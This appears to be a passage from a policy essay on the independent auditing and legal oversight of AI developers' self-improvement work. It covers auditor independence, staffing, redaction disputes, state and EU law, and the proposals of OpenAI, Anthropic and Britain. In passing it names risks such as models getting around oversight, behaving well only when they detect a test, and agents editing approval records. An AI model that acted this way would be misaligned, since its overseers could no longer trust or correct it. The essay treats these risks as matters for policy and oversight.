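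Financial ties create other conflicts of interest. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned the idea down, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published by Anthropic, says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The investment could train many evaluators, but it also gives Accenture a very large business relationship with Anthropic to protect.

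Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Auditors disclose their financial ties and get their income from a range of clients.
- Standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People wait for a set period before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.
- At AAL-3, the money comes from someone other than the company under audit.

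Having several clients protects an auditor from pressure less than it might in other industries, because so few companies build frontier models. An auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one leaves. Separating the auditor's pay from the company it audits would be a stronger protection. For example, every large developer could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use the fund to assign auditors. The developers would still be paying, but none could punish an auditor by withholding a fee. Developers seeking to influence audits would then have reason to lobby the body that assigns the auditors.

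Somebody also has to check the auditors. At present, evaluators largely write their own rules. Stosz of Transluce is the first-named author of AEF-1, and staff from Transluce, METR and Apollo Research worked on the paper by Brundage and colleagues. This is understandable, because few other people know enough to write the rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

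### Too few qualified people

A small team could audit the invented company's approvals. Examining the 400 protected changes and 90 ordinary ones, at half an hour each, takes 245 hours a quarter, and ten oral examinations take another 450 hours. The total is a little more than one person's full-time work. The auditors must also reconcile the computing records, plant faults, check samples of transcripts and interview staff, so a team of six, the number METR has at Anthropic, seems reasonable.

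Placing six auditors at each of five leading developers would require thirty people, and adding a second independent team of the same size at each would bring the total to sixty. The auditors need to understand training code, security and audit methods, and to recognise when a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, similarly said of Anthropic's announcement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

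Independence rules make auditors harder to find. The obvious candidates work at AI companies, and an audit organization can't offer them shares in a developer or let them keep the shares they have. A required two-year wait between jobs would exclude them until much of what they knew about their former employer's systems was out of date. The rule could instead bar people only from auditing a recent employer, although someone who has just left a rival of the audited company may hold grudges or be too curious about its secrets.

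Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in subcontractors and would accredit people by speciality. This seems the quickest way to increase the supply of auditors, because a financial auditor can learn to test approval records without knowing how to judge a grader. The lead auditor would still have to understand each part well enough to notice anything the specialists had all left unchecked.

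### Letting auditors see secrets

A company has good reason to worry about what auditors remember, because they may later work at a competitor. A nondisclosure agreement is hard to enforce against someone who uses what they learned only to avoid repeating a failed experiment. A waiting period helps here too. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors can't see directly.

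Showing material to only part of the team works if the others can rely on the colleagues who saw it. An AI summary is riskier, because AI readers made mistakes in METR's investigation at OpenAI. If the company's own model writes the summary, the auditor is also partly relying on the system under audit. Auditors should be able to open a random sample of the original documents and compare them with the summaries.

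Most of the important disputes will be about what the auditor may publish. The standard could list in advance what a company may redact, such as training methods, security details and personal data, and require a reason for each redaction. The company should never be allowed to redact the opinion itself, the assurance level, the number of exceptions or the fact that it refused access. If the company and the auditor disagree about any other redaction, someone who works for neither should read the passage and decide within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks. Under Transluce's terms, the final appeal goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

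## What laws require and what has been proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite outside reviewers and can withdraw those invitations. A law could make such reviews compulsory, but as of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require informed human approval of the changes that shape a successor model. Existing laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report some risks and incidents. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor.

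### Duties that are already law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, made the summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

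SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about whether it does. If the invented company's framework required two people to approve every protected change, California's attorney general could seek a penalty when the company broke that rule. A voluntary review standard could become partly enforceable this way, but the same provision gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

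New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, the state amended it to align it with California's law and gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could presumably use that power to fill in details without a new statute. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a model kept inside the company isn't automatically exempt. An earlier version required outside audits, but lawmakers dropped that clause after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

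Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, signed in July 2026. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The auditor must be experienced and must get all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm. Companies must publish the audit reports, with redactions, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the Illinois Senate Democrats.

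The auditor mainly tests whether a company met its own commitments. If the company's framework doesn't mention approval of code changes, the auditor may have no rule on this to test. A yearly audit is also slow, because the hypothetical company would train three models between audits.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code is more explicit about self-improvement than the state laws. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the things providers should consider when assessing risk, and its definition of loss of control includes AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. Providers that follow the code also assess risk during development and, in most cases,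 bring in outside evaluators, who test the model but don't audit who approved what. The Act's duties mainly concern models that a provider places on the European market, so it is uncertain whether they apply to a model that never leaves the company.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is mostly about hacking. As the Federation of American Scientists explains, it directs national security officials to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The government may then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to models that reach the threshold, before the first trusted partners get them. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But about ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing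 system in practice.

| Law | Models used only inside a company | Outside audit | Automated AI research | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In the framework and in confidential summaries | Not required | Indirectly, as a risk of losing control | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covers models developed in the state | Dropped | Follows California's approach | Department of Financial Services |
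| Illinois's SB 315 | As far as the company's framework covers them | Every year from 2028 | Indirectly, as a risk of losing control | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act and code | Uncertain if the model never reaches the market | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | Named in the code | European Commission |
| June 2026 executive order | Not its purpose | Not required | Not its purpose | Participation is voluntary |

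The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, while the hypothetical company spends $3 million on its chips every ten hours.

California's definition of a frontier model is a bigger problem because it may leave out some of the models that do Anthropic's research, even though the company itself is large enough to be covered. In 2025, lawmakers set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ training operations, including later reinforcement learning. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. The European threshold is ten times lower and would probably cover more of the models that do Anthropic's research.

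### Why rules tied to release come too late

Suppose the invented company uses each new model internally for ten weeks before releasing it. Its AI systems write about 1,230 code changes a week, so the new model could write about 12,300 before anyone outside the company tests it. About 300 protected changes would go through in that time. Since the company trains a new model roughly every 17 weeks, the next one would be more than half finished by then. If the company never released the model, a test required before release would never happen.

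A strict release rule might even make this worse, because a company could avoid the test by keeping its strongest model for its own research. The law should instead apply when a company first uses a model to work on another model. This seems practical, since Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company introduced a mandatory alignment test before broader internal use of Astra.

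### Directors may already have a duty to oversee it

Company law offers another route, which doesn't depend on any AI statute. Anthropic, like many American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Directors of a Delaware company breach their duties if, in bad faith, they make no effort to set up a way for the board to learn of serious risks, or set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Lawyers call this oversight duty the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case.

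In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

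Control over self-improvement is arguably just as central to a company whose only product is AI and whose models write most of its code. Directors who never asked who approves changes to the graders, or how anyone would stop a training run, would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors.

The argument is limited because shareholders have to show bad faith, and a mediocre reporting system is usually enough to defeat their claim. They also tend to sue after the harm, which could be too late in a case of runaway self-improvement. Courts are more willing to blame directors for ignoring legal obligations than for misjudging a business risk, and Blue Bell was subject to food safety laws. California's requirement that a company follow its own framework may therefore strengthen the case against an inattentive board. Directors can protect themselves fairly easily by getting a quarterly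 report from the head of internal audit, asking questions about it and recording the answers.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give most of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI would first develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would then periodically check developers' measurements, their internal use of highly capable models and their monitoring. A separate yearly audit would cover compliance with safety requirements. OpenAI proposes the periodic checks because it doubts that tests before release give governments enough visibility.

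Under the blueprint, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without the evaluation. The proposed federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

In September OpenAI proposed the idea internationally. It called for shared standards on measuring automated research, human oversight, and reporting incidents, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). The human oversight standards come closest of any of these plans to a review standard, since they would include deciding which automated research processes require immediate human review. Each country would choose whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI wants to build on AI safety institutes in ten countries, not including China. However,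 American and Chinese officials had just discussed warning each other about serious AI incidents, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). Common severity levels would make such warnings easier to interpret.

OpenAI's position has become stricter since June. Lehane wrote in September that governments should set shared conditions for slowing or stopping development. On 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require companies to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

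Amodei published Anthropic's plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the same day. It proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block risky training, which goes well beyond OpenAI's June blueprint. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits.

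A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker than what the essay proposed. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

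Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement under which humans would always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These headings are sensible but too general for a company to comply with, and governments still have to negotiate the details.

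| Proposal | Who would check | Who could stop a company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI and the assessors it certifies | Nobody under the blueprint's evaluation process |
| OpenAI's international standards, September | Each country decides | Each country decides |
| Anthropic's circulated bill, October | Evaluators without licences | A court, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's plan, November | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government |
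| Manchester Compact, November | Independent checkers, still to be defined | Still to be negotiated |

Other proposals concern the auditors. DLA Piper reports that a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organisations that large developers hire to audit them. In September OpenAI endorsed two California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. SB 813 would designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors.

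### Can lawmakers write a good standard yet?

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, agrees that the present situation is poor, since the public relies mainly on faith in the companies, whose labs face no cybersecurity rules. But he doubts that policymakers could design good standards yet.

California's computing threshold illustrates Ball's concern, since it was out of date within about a year and amending a statute takes time. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar weakness, because it depends on measures, thresholds and assessors that don't exist yet, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in its critique. Building them will take money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, along with guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI.

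But Ball's objection applies much more to some rules than to others. Nobody knows exactly how much automation is too much, so a fixed limit in a statute could easily be wrong. It is much easier to require companies to record who approved what, store those records where AI agents can't edit them, and show them to an auditor. Those duties would remain useful even if the limits changed every year, so lawmakers could put the duties in a statute and let an agency set the limits.

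### Who benefits from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry or its leading companies shape regulation for their own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related concern about Amodei's September essay. Karpf favours regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

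The companies have an interest in the outcome. A large developer can afford an audit that might ruin a startup, though the Illinois revenue threshold deals with most of that problem. A waiting period could also preserve the leader's advantage if it applied to everyone. The version Anthropic has adopted for itself applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for all companies would let those that are behind catch up.

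Industry influence may do more harm by weakening the rules, which is how New York lost its audit requirement. A federal law that imposed modest duties and cancelled stronger state laws would particularly benefit large developers, so its clause on state laws deserves as much scrutiny as its safety requirements. Having competitors, independent researchers and auditors help write the standard would also make regulatory capture harder.

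### Limiting self-improvement outright

Some critics think auditing self-improvement is the wrong goal, because people shouldn't allow self-improvement at all until they know how to control it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop rather than just slow down.

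Häggström was responding to Anthropic's promise not to use a frontier-advancing model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Parekh notes that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But Häggström supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, which is not much time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

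Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. OpenAI opposes fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, but wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. A legal limit would have to distinguish between the two. Restricting all AI-assisted development would stop most of what the leading companies now do, but if the limit covered only systems that work entirely alone, a company could avoid it by having one person approve whatever the agents proposed.

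Critics of auditing are right that an auditor can't make an unsafe process safe by documenting it. If nobody can understand the changes well enough to approve them, the company should stop making them. But to enforce a ban, inspectors would have to account for the company's computing power, read agent transcripts and question staff, so they would need much the same records and access as auditors under a review standard.
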